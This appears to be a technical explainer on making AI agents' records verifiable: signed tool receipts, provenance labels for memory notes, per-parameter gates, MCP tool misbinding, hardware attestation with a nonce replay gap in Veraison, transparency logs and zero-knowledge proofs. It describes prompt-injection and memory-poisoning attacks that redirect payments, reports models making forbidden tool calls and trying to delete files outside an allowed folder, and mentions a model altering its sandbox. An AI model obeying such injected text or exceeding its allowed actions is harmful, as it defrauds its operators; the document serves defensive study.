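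This last field also helps the program catch unsupported claims, such as a reply that an invoice was paid when the bank's tool returned an error. The program compares the agent's replies with the receipts. In 60 live runs, it flagged 25 of 26 unsupported replies, but also 13 of 34 accurate ones. Interpreting the model's prose is clearly the weak step, since the receipts themselves verified correctly.

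A receipt does not protect against a tool that misreports its result. It also covers only calls that pass through the program, so if the agent can run shell commands or open web pages directly, those actions leave no receipt.

### Who signs the receipt

In Maxwell's design, the signing key is held by the agent's host, the machine or company that runs the agent. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that this lets the party under examination control the record. Dai and colleagues' experiment with falsified logs showed why that matters. The tool could sign instead, as in Signet, a project Figuera mentions in which the tool's server signs its responses with its own key.

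Figuera's own protocol, Sello, moves the signature to the service that receives the call, such as the factory's bank:

1. The factory gives its agent a signed access token that contains the factory's public encryption key.
2. The agent presents the token with its payment order. The bank verifies the token and processes the order.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the hashes of the order and its answer, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the factory can read it, signs it, and publishes it in a transparency log.
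4. The factory finds the receipt by the hash of the token, verifies the bank's signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent never holds the bank's key, so it can't alter this record or invent a payment the bank did not see. It also can't swap in another recipient's encryption key, because that would invalidate the signature on the token.

| Signer | What a valid receipt shows | Who could still fake it |
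|---|---|---|
| The agent's host | The host recorded this result for this call | Whoever controls the host |
| The tool | The tool returned this result | Whoever controls the tool |
| The service called | The service recorded this call and this answer | The service |

The service's signature is the best of these for auditing the agent. If the agent paid account 9902 and deleted the payment from its own log, the bank's receipt would still show it. But the receipt would arrive too late to stop the payment. Figuera also concedes that an agent can avoid services that issue receipts, that a service can collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

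The factory can reasonably start with receipts from the host for its own notes, because it has to trust that machine anyway. An outside auditor has less reason to accept them, though protecting the signing key in hardware can help.

The receipt for the fraudulent email is as valid as the receipt for the invoice, no matter who signs them, because the mail service did deliver both.

### Separate keys by type of origin

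Maxwell's program also controls what the agent may store. It sorts content by origin into seven types, including explicit statements by the user, facts the user confirmed and verified tool results. Five types have their own signing keys. The other two, the model's own prose and untrusted text from tools or web pages, have none. The database accepts only records with a valid signature of the right type.

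The model can't turn a guess into a verified fact by writing it down confidently, because the program has no function that would sign it. In Maxwell's tests, the database refused all 100 unauthorised records, half model prose and half signed with forged keys, and accepted all 200 authorised ones, as its design requires. However, the five keys come from one master secret, so anyone who steals it can sign as any of the five types.

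A model wrote the note about invoice 1187 based on email text, so the database would reject it unless, for example, a person confirmed it. This is safe but severely restrictive, because summaries of outside documents are much of what would be useful to store in an agent's memory.

### Checking notes before the model reads them

A check at retrieval protects against notes that got into memory some other way. The admission check that Leong tested requires every stored record to carry a tag that software outside the model computes with a secret key. When the agent retrieves a record, the software checks the tag, the record's age and whether its one-time number has been used before. It drops any record that fails a check or has no tag.

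The 750 rejections Leong reports follow from how the code works, since it compares tags and a wrong tag doesn't match. They don't measure how a model would have behaved. The errors that turned up in code that looked correct are more informative. One record dated 600 seconds in the future passed the age check because its computed age was negative, and Leong had to correct the check.

In another error, a model tried 34 times to delete files through a link that was inside the folder where deletion was allowed but led outside it. A check that followed the link before comparing paths denied all 34 attempts, which would have been allowed if the check had compared only the text of the path.

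In a separate experiment on model behavior, Leong gave 37 models prepared conversations containing attacks, and then the same conversations with the unverified content replaced by a notice that verification had failed. This simulated an admission check without running one. The average rate of forbidden tool calls fell from 45.2 to 2.5 percent. With the notice in place, models made no forbidden calls in 10,245 responses to conversations where the attack was a forged memory record or a false tool result. All the remaining calls came from conversations that still contained a general request, such as to "proceed with the scheduled maintenance", after the hostile text was removed.

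If the admission check covers only memory, a false tool result reaches the model unchecked. The email about account 9902 would arrive this way. Leong concludes that every channel for outside content needs the check. But dropping all unsigned email would also drop most genuine messages, so the software has to admit some unverified content and keep track of it.

Leong's test accepted records for 300 seconds and used each one-time number once, but the factory's agent needs its note a week later and may read it several times. The factory would have to accept records for longer, allow repeated reading, and rely on the due date to retire old notes.

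The note with account 9902 would pass even with every channel covered, because the agent wrote it in the normal way and the factory's software gave it a valid tag.

### Labels that pass from sources to notes

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) addresses this case by storing each note with a list of its parents, the items that were in the model's context when it wrote the note. It also stores hashes of the source and the context, and a label for the note's origin: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted sources, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external. A signature covers the whole entry, so nobody without the key can change a label or remove a parent undetected. A log of the entries makes later deletions visible.

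A new note $c$ gets its label from its parents:

$$\ell(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \ell(p)$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of parents, and $w(p,c)$ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how much parent $p$ influenced the note. The bracket is 1 if this estimate exceeds the threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. The note therefore takes the worst label among the parents whose estimated influence exceeds $\tau$.

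Suppose the factory gives label 0 to invoices with a valid signature from a known supplier, and the unsigned email has label 3. If both count in full, the note's label is $\max(0, 3) = 3$. The note and any later summary of it keep this label for as long as the agent stores them. The agent can still use the note to answer questions, but not to justify a payment.

Estimating influence is the difficult part. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, which misses nothing but labels many harmless notes as untrusted. A second method uses another language model to score each parent. A third reads the model's attention weights. It requires an open model, and Ouyang and Hou haven't tested it yet.

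Scoring makes the labels more precise but can lose them altogether. With a threshold of 0.3, an external parent with a score of 0.5 passes on its label. If an attacker gets the score down to 0.2, the label disappears and the system treats the note as trusted. Long chains have the same problem. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose scores start at 0.9 and fall by 30 percent at each rewriting. At the fifth rewriting the score is

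$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22,$$

which is below 0.3, so a note that the agent has summarised five times over becomes trusted. The label also disappears if the software fails to record a parent at all.

So by default, the system trusts a note when it finds no strong untrusted parent. For payments, the opposite default is much more sensible. Ouyang and Hou offer stricter settings that count any recorded untrusted parent and refuse sensitive actions based on notes without parents. Under these settings, a user's own reminder to send an email needs a fresh confirmation, because it has no parents either.

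### Which origin may supply which value

A label for the whole note is still too crude. The amount and the invoice number in it are correct, and only the account number is false. MemLineage therefore has a second layer, a gate that inspects each sensitive tool call before it runs. For every tool, the operator lists the types of origin that may supply each parameter. For the factory's payment tool the rules might be:

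| Parameter | Permitted origins | Value in the note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Supplier file, or a person's confirmation | 9902 | Rejected; the supplier file has 4417 |
| Amount | Signed invoice that matches the order | 3,200 euros | Accepted after a look at the invoice |
| Reference | Any | 1187 | Accepted |

The supplier file is the factory's own record and contains the account number from the first contract. When the gate rejects a value, it can block the call, refer it to a person, rerun the model without the untrusted note, or replace the value with one from a permitted origin. The last option, which Ouyang and Hou call repair, would change 9902 to 4417 and let the payment go ahead.

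When an account number doesn't match, it seems better for the agent to stop and ask than to repair it, though repair is convenient. The mismatch may be an attempted fraud, which the factory would want to know about, or the supplier may have changed banks. In either case, paying the old account without mentioning the mismatch isn't obviously right.

The note has label 3, so the gate must find the amount in the invoice before accepting it. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) describes records that make this possible. Each record links a statement by the agent to a version of a document, the position of the supporting passage, the passage's text and its hash. The factory's software could open the stored invoice, verify the supplier's signature, and read "3,200" at the recorded position. If the agent copied the number exactly, this check comes close to extending the supplier's signature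 to the note.

The scheme works less well for a sentence, because a correct link doesn't show that the passage supports what the agent wrote. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the system rejected all 144 tampered records but accepted all 16 misleading claims, because it judged support only by shared words. In a separate test on 384 pairs of claims and passages, a better method still accepted 7.3 percent of unsupported claims. The scheme also relies on the program that records the agent's work to record it accurately.

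### What the tests of MemLineage measured

Ouyang and Hou ran three kinds of attack in a simulation with a fixed attacker and no real language model. In the first, the attacker's notes lacked an accepted signature. In the second, the agent stored hostile content under its own valid signature. In the third, the agent summarised an outside text and stored the summary, as with the invoice. Signatures alone stopped only the first, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four harmless tasks. As with Leong's rejections, the program's rules determine these outcomes in advance.

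They also ran the third attack on real models, which read a vendor's document in one session and had only their own summary of it in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never did. With MemLineage, none of them sent it. The trials show that some models are vulnerable, but there are too few to give a precise rate.

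The last test used six banking tasks with attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agent security. Here the gate sat between GPT-5.3-Codex and its tools:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal agent, no defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Normal agent, gate with repair | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gullible agent, no defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gullible agent, gate that only refuses | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
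| Gullible agent, gate with repair | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The gullible agent was told to treat records in tool results as instructions. The gate stopped the attacks, and repair rescued some tasks that a plain refusal would have left unfinished. But the trusted values were the benchmark's own correct answers. A factory would match these results only if its supplier file were complete and correct.

Writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.08, a negligible time compared with a call to a language model.

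### Which server a tool belongs to

The payment rule refers to the supplier file, which the agent consults through a tool, so a reliable answer depends on the agent choosing the right tool. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to an agent. Each server gives its tools a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the language model chooses among the tools.

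Suppose the factory connects its agent to its accounting server and to a free currency converter that an attacker runs. Without breaking into anything, the attacker can give the converter a tool with the same name as the accounting server's supplier lookup and have it return 9902. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) calls this failure provider misbinding, in which a request meant for one provider goes to another provider's tool.

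The test used one honest server, which offered a tool for fetching and storing data, and one hostile server. The hostile tool's name was either identical to the honest tool's or unrelated to it. Its description was unrelated, copied from the honest tool, or similar in meaning with added claims of authority. Its inputs either fitted the task or didn't. The test covered all twelve combinations on five models.

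Hostile tools that bore little resemblance to the real one were mostly harmless. The worst failures came when a hostile tool had the real tool's name, a fitting description and fitting inputs. Even without a matching name, an authoritative description with fitting inputs could mislead a model. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the hostile tool in such cases. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked which provider the user meant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. Asking is safer, but it shows that the model had no way to tell the two tools apart.

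According to Anbiaee and colleagues, MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server but doesn't require an identity that ties a tool to its provider across servers. Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026) add in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* that the basic protocol doesn't require a signature or a freshness check on a tool request before it runs. According to these two 2026 accounts, signing in MCP is left to the operator, so an agent can't assume that a server does it.

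Jamshidi and colleagues propose putting each tool request in a signed, time-limited record and refusing any request without a valid one. They report that their system rejected more than 98.7 percent of expired, malformed, replayed and forbidden requests. That is a little surprising, since checks of this kind should catch every case. Their proposal also wouldn't prevent misbinding by itself, because the software can validly sign a request to the wrong server.

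The factory can fix this in its own software. The software stores the accounting server's public key or certificate, and the payment rule specifies the server as well as the tool. The software rejects a supplier lookup from any other server, whatever its name. The receipts should identify the server too. Maxwell's list of receipt fields includes the tool's name but not its provider, so a factory with several servers would need to add the provider or use a separate signing key for each server.

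### When everything becomes untrusted

Labels that spread from sources to notes can soon cover most of an agent's memory. Suppose 5 percent of the items an agent reads are untrusted, and each note draws on ten items picked at random. The share of untrusted notes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If each weekly summary then draws on ten of these notes, about 99 percent of the summaries will be untrusted. In practice the figure would be lower, because real notes share sources, but still high. A gate that blocked every payment with an untrusted item in the context would block nearly all payments.

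Ouyang and Hou compared such a gate with rules for individual parameters. In 13 simulated tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, the crude gate allowed none of the intended actions. The parameter rules allowed 9 and still blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

Another way to limit the spread is to let somebody remove a label. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attack that hides instructions in the logo of an email signature. The logo looks normal, and the instructions appear only when a tool decodes the image. The software between the agent and its tools then attaches a signed "untrusted" label. It also keeps its own list of what has entered each context, so an agent under the attacker's influence can't get around the block by presenting a valid label for some other, trusted item.

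All the attacks worked without a defence, 62.5 percent got past a keyword filter, and none got past the labels. But the labels also blocked a third of legitimate tasks until the experimenters added an audited procedure for declaring content trusted. All the legitimate tasks then succeeded, and the attacks still failed.

The confirmation procedure is now the obvious target. A clerk who confirms forty items a day will probably confirm account 9902 as well. Rare, specific confirmations would be better. For example, the agent could ask only about a new account number and show the old one beside it.

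### Genuine content without the authority to instruct

Labels and signatures don't establish what a known sender is entitled to request. Suppose the supplier's signed invoice includes the line "Please send us your current customer list for our records." The signature is valid and the supplier wrote the line, but the supplier has no right to the list, and signing the request doesn't give it one.

Leong tested a similar case, in which a legitimate program signs whatever it receives, including an attacker's text. The signed text passed the admission check, and four models tried to carry out its instruction in 62 to 100 percent of trials. The software checked permissions before running a protected tool and blocked any action that lacked one. When the action was permitted, the tool often ran, as in the 31 of 42 deletions described earlier.

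The rules for parameters are more precise than a general permission. They let an amount come from the supplier's invoice, but not the recipient of the customer list. They apply whether or not the model detects a problem, which matters because models are poor at weighing sources. But the factory has to write the rules, and each one requires a judgement about its business that no cryptographic check can make.

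A signed notice of a new bank account is hard to judge. The supplier should know its own account number best, but a thief with the supplier's signing key could send the same notice. The factory can reasonably decide not to act on any emailed change of account, signed or not, until somebody has called the supplier on the telephone number in the original contract.

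## Another agent's logs: attestation by hardware

An agent sometimes has to rely on a log that another company's agent wrote. The company usually holds the key that signs the log, so a valid signature rules out forgery by outsiders but not by the company. Remote attestation adds a signature from a chip whose key the company isn't supposed to be able to extract. Attestation can reveal that somebody has replaced a program or a model, but it can't show that a logged event happened. It is weakest against a suspect who can open the machine.

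Suppose the supplier's inspection agent tests 50 bolts from each batch. It records the force at which each bolt breaks, and a language model assesses the readings. The contract specifies the model version and requires the agent to reject any batch in which a bolt breaks below 40 kilonewtons. For batch 512, the log has a valid signature and gives a lowest breaking force of 43 kilonewtons. But the supplier controls the agent that produced the log, a problem that Sokolov (2026) describes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* as "the witness is also the suspect". The supplier could have switched to a more lenient model, or changed a 37 to a 43 and signed the log again.

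### Roles and steps

The draft *Remote Attestation Procedures Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2020) describes a general scheme for assessing a remote machine. The IETF, which publishes many internet standards, released the final version as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The attester is the machine being assessed, which here belongs to the supplier. The verifier checks a signed statement from that machine. The relying party, here the factory's purchasing agent, acts on the verifier's result. The chip's maker vouches for the chip's key, and another party provides reference values, which are the expected measurements of the approved software.

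Many machines use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and a set of registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement $m$:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so a program that starts later can't erase the trace of an earlier one. Attestation then takes five steps, each with its own assumptions:

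1. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one and extends a register before running it. This assumes that the first program is genuine, since nothing has measured it, and that the measurements include everything that matters. They include the inspection model only if the supplier has arranged this, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, on the assumption that nobody can predict it.
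3. The TPM signs a quote, a statement that contains the nonce $n$ and a hash of the selected registers: $Q = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{TPM}}, (H(R_1 \| \dots \| R_k), n))$. This assumes that the key has never left the chip and that the maker only vouches for keys in genuine chips.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the maker's certificate, and compares the nonce with the one it sent and the registers with the reference values. This assumes that somebody knows which software produces those values.
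5. The verifier sends its result to the purchasing agent, which decides what to do with the log. This assumes that the verifier is independent of the supplier. The factory can avoid that assumption by running the verifier itself.

Enclaves follow much the same procedure, except that the processor itself signs the measurement.

### Knowing which software a hash stands for

A matching measurement is of little use if only the supplier knows what software it represents. The usual solution is to publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone can compute the expected hash. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) points out that one honest person who rebuilds the software and gets a different hash is then enough to expose a substitution.

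Their own pilot shows how hard this is in practice. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions inside an enclave on Google's cloud, so that the evaluators couldn't copy the model and Google couldn't read the questions. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because they need private signing keys as inputs. Some of Google's model code was also closed to inspection. Google supplied both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluator knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a pilot, but the factory shouldn't accept a similar one from a supplier it suspects.

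The supplier could also keep one machine with the approved software just to answer the verifier, and run the inspections on another. In Trask and colleagues' design, the enclave generates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public key in the signed report. A user who sets up an encrypted connection with that key is talking to the attested software, not just to someone who can obtain a valid report. The inspection agent could sign its log with the private key from such a pair to tie the log to the attested program.

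### Binding a log entry to the machine

Sokolov's design connects attestation to an "action evidence package", a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it, which inputs and tools it used, and what resulted. The records can form a hash chain.

A quote has a field for data from outside the TPM, normally the nonce. Sokolov also uses this field for the outcome. For batch 512, the software would hash the outcome, combine the hash with the verifier's nonce, and request a quote from the TPM covering the combined value and the registers. If the supplier later changed 43 to 45 in the record, the hash of the changed outcome would no longer match the quote.

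He tested this on a software TPM, a program that imitates the chip, with a simple verifier he wrote himself:

| What Sokolov changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Attested |
| The measurement that stands for the model | Contested: the registers don't match |
| The nonce, while replaying the first quote | Expired |
| The outcome, while keeping the first quote | Rejected |

The design should produce these results, and the test mainly shows that the parts fit together. The test used a made-up model hash and a synthetic record, and it didn't check a chip maker's certificates. A software TPM gives no protection against the machine's owner, who can read its key. Sokolov planned a run on a real chip at an IETF event in July 2026, but his papers report no results from one.

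In a second paper, *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) replaced his own verifier with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier that began at the chip designer Arm. This time he extended a register with the hash of the outcome and left only the nonce in the free field. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected two others, one with a different outcome and one with an altered byte.

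The second arrangement looks less practical than the free field. The register that holds the outcome is part of the reference value, so somebody has to give the verifier the hash of the correct outcome beforehand. Sokolov did this himself for the test. In practice, the hash would probably come from the supplier, who could just as easily provide a false one. The register also keeps its history until the machine restarts, so each new inspection would need a new reference value.

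Both arrangements protect the record only after the quote is made. Sokolov assumes an attacker who can write any record and request quotes. If this attacker changes the 37 to a 43 before requesting the quote, the TPM signs a hash of the false outcome, and every check passes. Attestation helps here only if no program other than the measured software can request these quotes and that software copies the readings faithfully.

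It would also help if the attestation covered the inputs. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes this for funding agencies that use a model to score applications. The enclave would sign a record that links the output to hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text the model read, and to the measurement of the model and scoring rules. With a similar record for batch 512, an auditor who had the raw readings could tell whether any had disappeared before the model saw the data. Bicakci adds that attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

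The auditor can't always check the model's answer by rerunning it. Models often generate text partly at random, and even with the same random numbers, small rounding differences between machines can change the result. The quote ties the answer to a machine in a particular state, but it doesn't establish that the model would produce the same answer again.

The design in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) is an individual proposal that no IETF working group has adopted. In the sixth revision of the draft, dated 31 August, Sokolov asks whether existing standards already cover the idea. He also states that binding a record to a machine doesn't turn a self-reported action into an observed fact.

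### The nonce that Veraison didn't compare

Sokolov found a more immediately useful result when he moved his four cases to Veraison and couldn't reproduce the "expired" verdict. He searched the code for Veraison's tpm-enacttrust scheme, which checks quotes from one kind of TPM client, and found no mention of the nonce.

Veraison created a new nonce for every session and repeated it in its signed result, but the scheme never compared that nonce with the one inside the quote. It checked only the signature and the registers, so it approved old quotes as well as new ones. Including the nonce in the result made the problem worse, because it looked like proof that the nonces had been compared.

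The supplier could have exploited this by replaying an old quote. On Monday its machine runs the approved model, and the supplier saves a quote containing Monday's nonce. On Tuesday it installs the lenient model. On Friday the factory's verifier sends a new nonce, and the supplier replies with Monday's quote. The signature is valid and the registers match, so the verifier approves a machine that no longer runs the approved model. The supplier can keep reusing the quote until somebody changes the key or the reference values.

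Sokolov read the code of four other schemes. Veraison's second TPM scheme, parsec-tpm, had the same gap, though he didn't run an attack to confirm it. The three schemes for other kinds of hardware all compared the nonce.

His fix adds one line that extracts the nonce from the quote, and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. With both in place, Veraison approved a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a later one. The policy also has to convert between two text encodings of the nonce, because comparing them directly could reject genuine quotes.

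Sokolov says he reported the gap to the project on 28 June 2026. A contributor proposed a change on 10 July, and a maintainer approved it. The change extracts the nonce and adds replay tests but doesn't include Sokolov's policy, so an operator may still have to add the comparison. Sokolov doesn't say whether the project has merged it.

Another verifier, Keylime, sent the same nonce every time in push mode, where the monitored machine submits its quotes without waiting for a request. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-6420*, an attacker with full control of such a machine could stockpile valid quotes before tampering with it and use them afterwards. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-q8w6-w55c-ccv5* (2026), published on 11 May, rates the flaw as medium severity.

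Both projects were built to verify machines, but both handled the nonce incorrectly. The factory can test its own verifier in a few minutes by submitting yesterday's quote in a new session. If the verifier approves the quote, the factory has the same problem. Sokolov's draft now requires the nonce comparison in any format meant to show that a record and its quote belong to the same period.

A nonce also requires someone to send it when the quote is made. An agent that inspects bolts at three in the morning may have no relying party online, and an auditor may not look at the log until a year later. RFC 9334 allows the quote to contain a timestamp from a synchronised clock instead, or an epoch identifier, which is a value that a trusted party distributes at intervals. If the identifier changes every hour, a quote containing the current one must have been made since the hour began, though the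 supplier could reuse that quote until the hour ends.

### A fresh quote of old measurements

As with the supplier's price list, a nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may be much older. An Internet-Draft on certificate requests by the IETF (2026) notes that a new nonce requires a new signature but doesn't cause the machine to collect its measurements again. The times are

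$$t_{\text{load}} \le t_{\text{quote}} \le t_{\text{use}},$$

and the nonce gives a limit only for the middle one.

Suppose the supplier's machine started on the 1st and loaded the approved software. On the 10th, somebody uses a bug to change the inspection program in memory, without loading a new file. When the verifier asks for a quote on the 20th, the registers still hold the values from the 1st, so the quote is fresh and correct but doesn't show the change. The supplier could also change the software after the quote. If the quote is from 9:00 and the inspection from 9:05, the supplier has five minutes to load something else.

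Requesting a quote for each log entry shortens the second gap. The first gap is harder to address, because even systems that measure further programs as they load can miss a change in the memory of a running program. Trask and colleagues recommend removing access routes such as remote login for administrators, because an administrator could otherwise change the code after the enclave has reported the code's hash.

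They also speculate that if a powerful model tried to alter its own sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, which measures each layer of software as it loads. The machine would also need to keep measuring itself while it ran, and something would have to stop it when the hash changed.

### When the suspect owns the machine

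Hardware attestation depends on the signing key staying inside the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each places a small device between the processor and its memory.

An enclave encrypts what it writes to memory, but on the affected server processors, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An observer who records the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to work out secret keys while the processor was computing signatures. WireTap recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail recovered one from a machine with the newer DDR5. TEE.fail also recovered secrets from a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology, and it puts the cost of its equipment at under 1,000 dollars. Battering RAM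 used a cheaper device to redirect memory accesses.

An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a statement that any program they choose is running in an enclave, even on a machine with no working enclave. The statement passes the verifier's checks because the maker's certificate is genuine, the measurement matches and the nonce is new. The maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft.

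Intel and AMD essentially replied that their memory encryption isn't designed to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. Their position is consistent, but it offers little reassurance when the supplier keeps the machine in its own building and so has that access. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to defeat an enclave. Given these attacks, a cloud company willing to tamper with its own servers might not need the chip maker's help.

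A separate TPM chip keeps its key out of main memory, so these attacks don't transfer to it directly. But it signs whatever measurements it receives, and those travel over wires the owner can reach. Sokolov's threat model excludes physical attacks and stolen keys, which are some of the best options for the operator, the suspect he is most concerned about.

The machine's location may therefore matter more than which chip it contains. If the supplier runs its inspection agent on a rented cloud server, the supplier can't attach a device to the memory without help from the cloud company's staff. The factory would then rely on the cloud company's guards and reputation as well as on the chip. The attestation should also show whose data centre the machine is in, because an ordinary hardware certificate shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. For an order worth a few thousand euros, the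 supplier probably wouldn't bother with a memory attack, because connecting a false sensor is easier.

### Depositing records with somebody else

The supplier could instead hand its records to an outsider as it writes them. The IETF's work on this is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service enters it in an append-only log and returns a receipt. Relying parties check the receipt later.

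Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts this to agents. The company that runs the agent is the issuer. The log belongs to an "evidence custodian" with no stake in what the agent does. The agent's operator must submit one record for every action with real consequences, such as a payment, a contract or a decision that affects somebody's rights. Each record has a sequence number and contains hashes of the input, the outcome and every tool call. The records form a chain:

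$$c_i = H\big(H(p_i) \,\|\, c_{i-1} \,\|\, t_i \,\|\, a\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the content of record $i$, $t_i$ the time of the action and $a$ the agent's identifier. The custodian checks that each new record continues the chain before admitting it. The operator can remove confidential details before signing, but must leave a hash of each original value. In a dispute, the supplier can then produce the removed reading and show that it matches the hash.

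Once the custodian has the record for batch 512, the supplier can't change or delete it without the custodian's help. This protection needs no special hardware, and nobody can defeat it with a device on a memory bus. The factory should rely on when the custodian admitted the record rather than on $t_i$, because the supplier's own software writes $t_i$. If the record arrived two weeks after the test, the supplier had two weeks to alter it.

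But the supplier also decides what to submit. Emirdag's rules call for a complete sequence, and the custodian would notice if record 88 followed record 86. It would notice nothing if the supplier tested a bad batch, gave the test no number, and repeated it with better bolts. Emirdag concedes that a record shows what somebody recorded and not whether it was correct. The two methods therefore stop different kinds of cheating:

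| What the supplier does | Remote attestation | Independent log |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a record a month later | Detected if the factory has a quote that covers the record | Detected |
| Deletes the latest records | Not detected by itself | Detected if they had reached the custodian |
| Uses a more lenient model | Detected if the machine measures the model and the key is safe | Not detected |
| Leaves out a failed test | Prevented only if the measured software records every test | Not detected |
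| Connects a false sensor | Not detected | Not detected |

For an important log, the factory could reasonably ask for both hardware attestation and an independent log. If it can have only one, the independent log is probably the better start, since it is simpler and doesn't depend on the supplier's machine room. It works best when the supplier has to submit each reading before knowing whether the batch will pass.

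Neither proposal for applying these methods to agents is a standard yet. Emirdag's draft is a first version from April 2026 that expires on 15 October 2026, and it cites the general SCITT architecture as a draft too. Sokolov's expires on 4 March 2027 unless he renews it. Internet-Drafts have no formal standing, and the IETF advises citing them only as work in progress. The general framework for attestation, RFC 9334, is more settled, and a standard token format, RFC 9711, has existed since 2025. The common vocabulary for a verifier's results was still a draft in mid-2026.

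A factory that buys from the supplier today would therefore need a contract that specifies its own formats, reference values and custodian. It could also break a few bolts from batch 512 itself, which is the only check here that detects a false sensor.

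## A fact about private data: zero-knowledge proofs between agents

An agent sometimes has to show that a number satisfies a rule without revealing the number. For simple rules, such as an upper limit, a zero-knowledge proof can do this in a few milliseconds. But the proof is about the number the agent committed to, which the agent may have made up.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a working prototype. A trading agent has prepared a $7.35 million order for a private client, and a risk agent must confirm that the order is within the $10 million limit before it goes out. At present, the trading agent would usually either send the order's details or write "I checked, the amount is within the limit." The details are personal data that the risk agent doesn't need, and EU data protection law requires companies to limit such data to what is necessary.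 The written assurance is weak evidence, because hidden instructions in something the trading agent read could have made it write that sentence.

In Gopalakrishna's design, the trading agent's software sends a proof to a program called the proof gateway. The gateway verifies the proof and sends the risk agent a yes and a reference to a log entry. The gateway contains no language model, so a persuasive message can't change its answer.

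A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement (completeness), a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

### Committing to the amount

The software first fixes the amount with a Pedersen commitment:

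$$C = vG + rH$$

Here $v$ is the amount in cents, 735,000,000, and $r$ is a large random number that the software keeps secret. $G$ and $H$ are public points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with its own rule for addition. The notation $vG$ means $G$ added to itself $v$ times. The results repeat after $q$ additions, where $q$ is a huge prime number, so the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock.

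Ordinary numbers on a clock with 101 hours can illustrate this. Let $G = 5$ and $H = 37$, and suppose the limit is 10 and the amount is 7. With $r = 12$,

$$C = 7 \cdot 5 + 12 \cdot 37 = 479 \equiv 75 \pmod{101}.$$

The gateway receives only the 75. An amount of 8 with $r = 61$ would also give 75, and every other amount gives 75 for some $r$. An observer therefore can't learn anything about the amount from the commitment alone, even with unlimited computing power.

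In the example, an agent that finds the 61 can cheat by later claiming that it committed to 8. Finding it is easy with 101 hours. On a real curve, the agent would need to know the number $x$ for which $H = xG$, and nobody knows a practical way to compute it. Whoever sets up the system must choose $H$ so that nobody, including them, knows $x$.

### From a limit to two ranges

The gateway knows the limit, so it can compute a commitment to the unused part of the limit, $d = \text{cap} - v$, without the agent's help:

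$$C_d = \text{cap} \cdot G - C = (\text{cap} - v)G - rH$$

In the example, $10 \cdot 5 - 75 = -25 \equiv 76$. The result is a commitment to 3 with the random number $-12$, since $3 \cdot 5 - 12 \cdot 37 = -429 \equiv 76$. The gateway computed this commitment without learning the 7 or the 3, and the agent had no chance to use a different amount.

The agent now proves that $v$ and $d$ both lie between 0 and $2^n - 1$. With $n = 4$, the range is 0 to 15:

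| Committed amount $v$ | Unused part $d = 10 - v$ | Is $v$ in range? | Is $d$ in range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | −2, which wraps to 99 | Yes | No |
| −5, which wraps to 96 | 15 | No | Yes |

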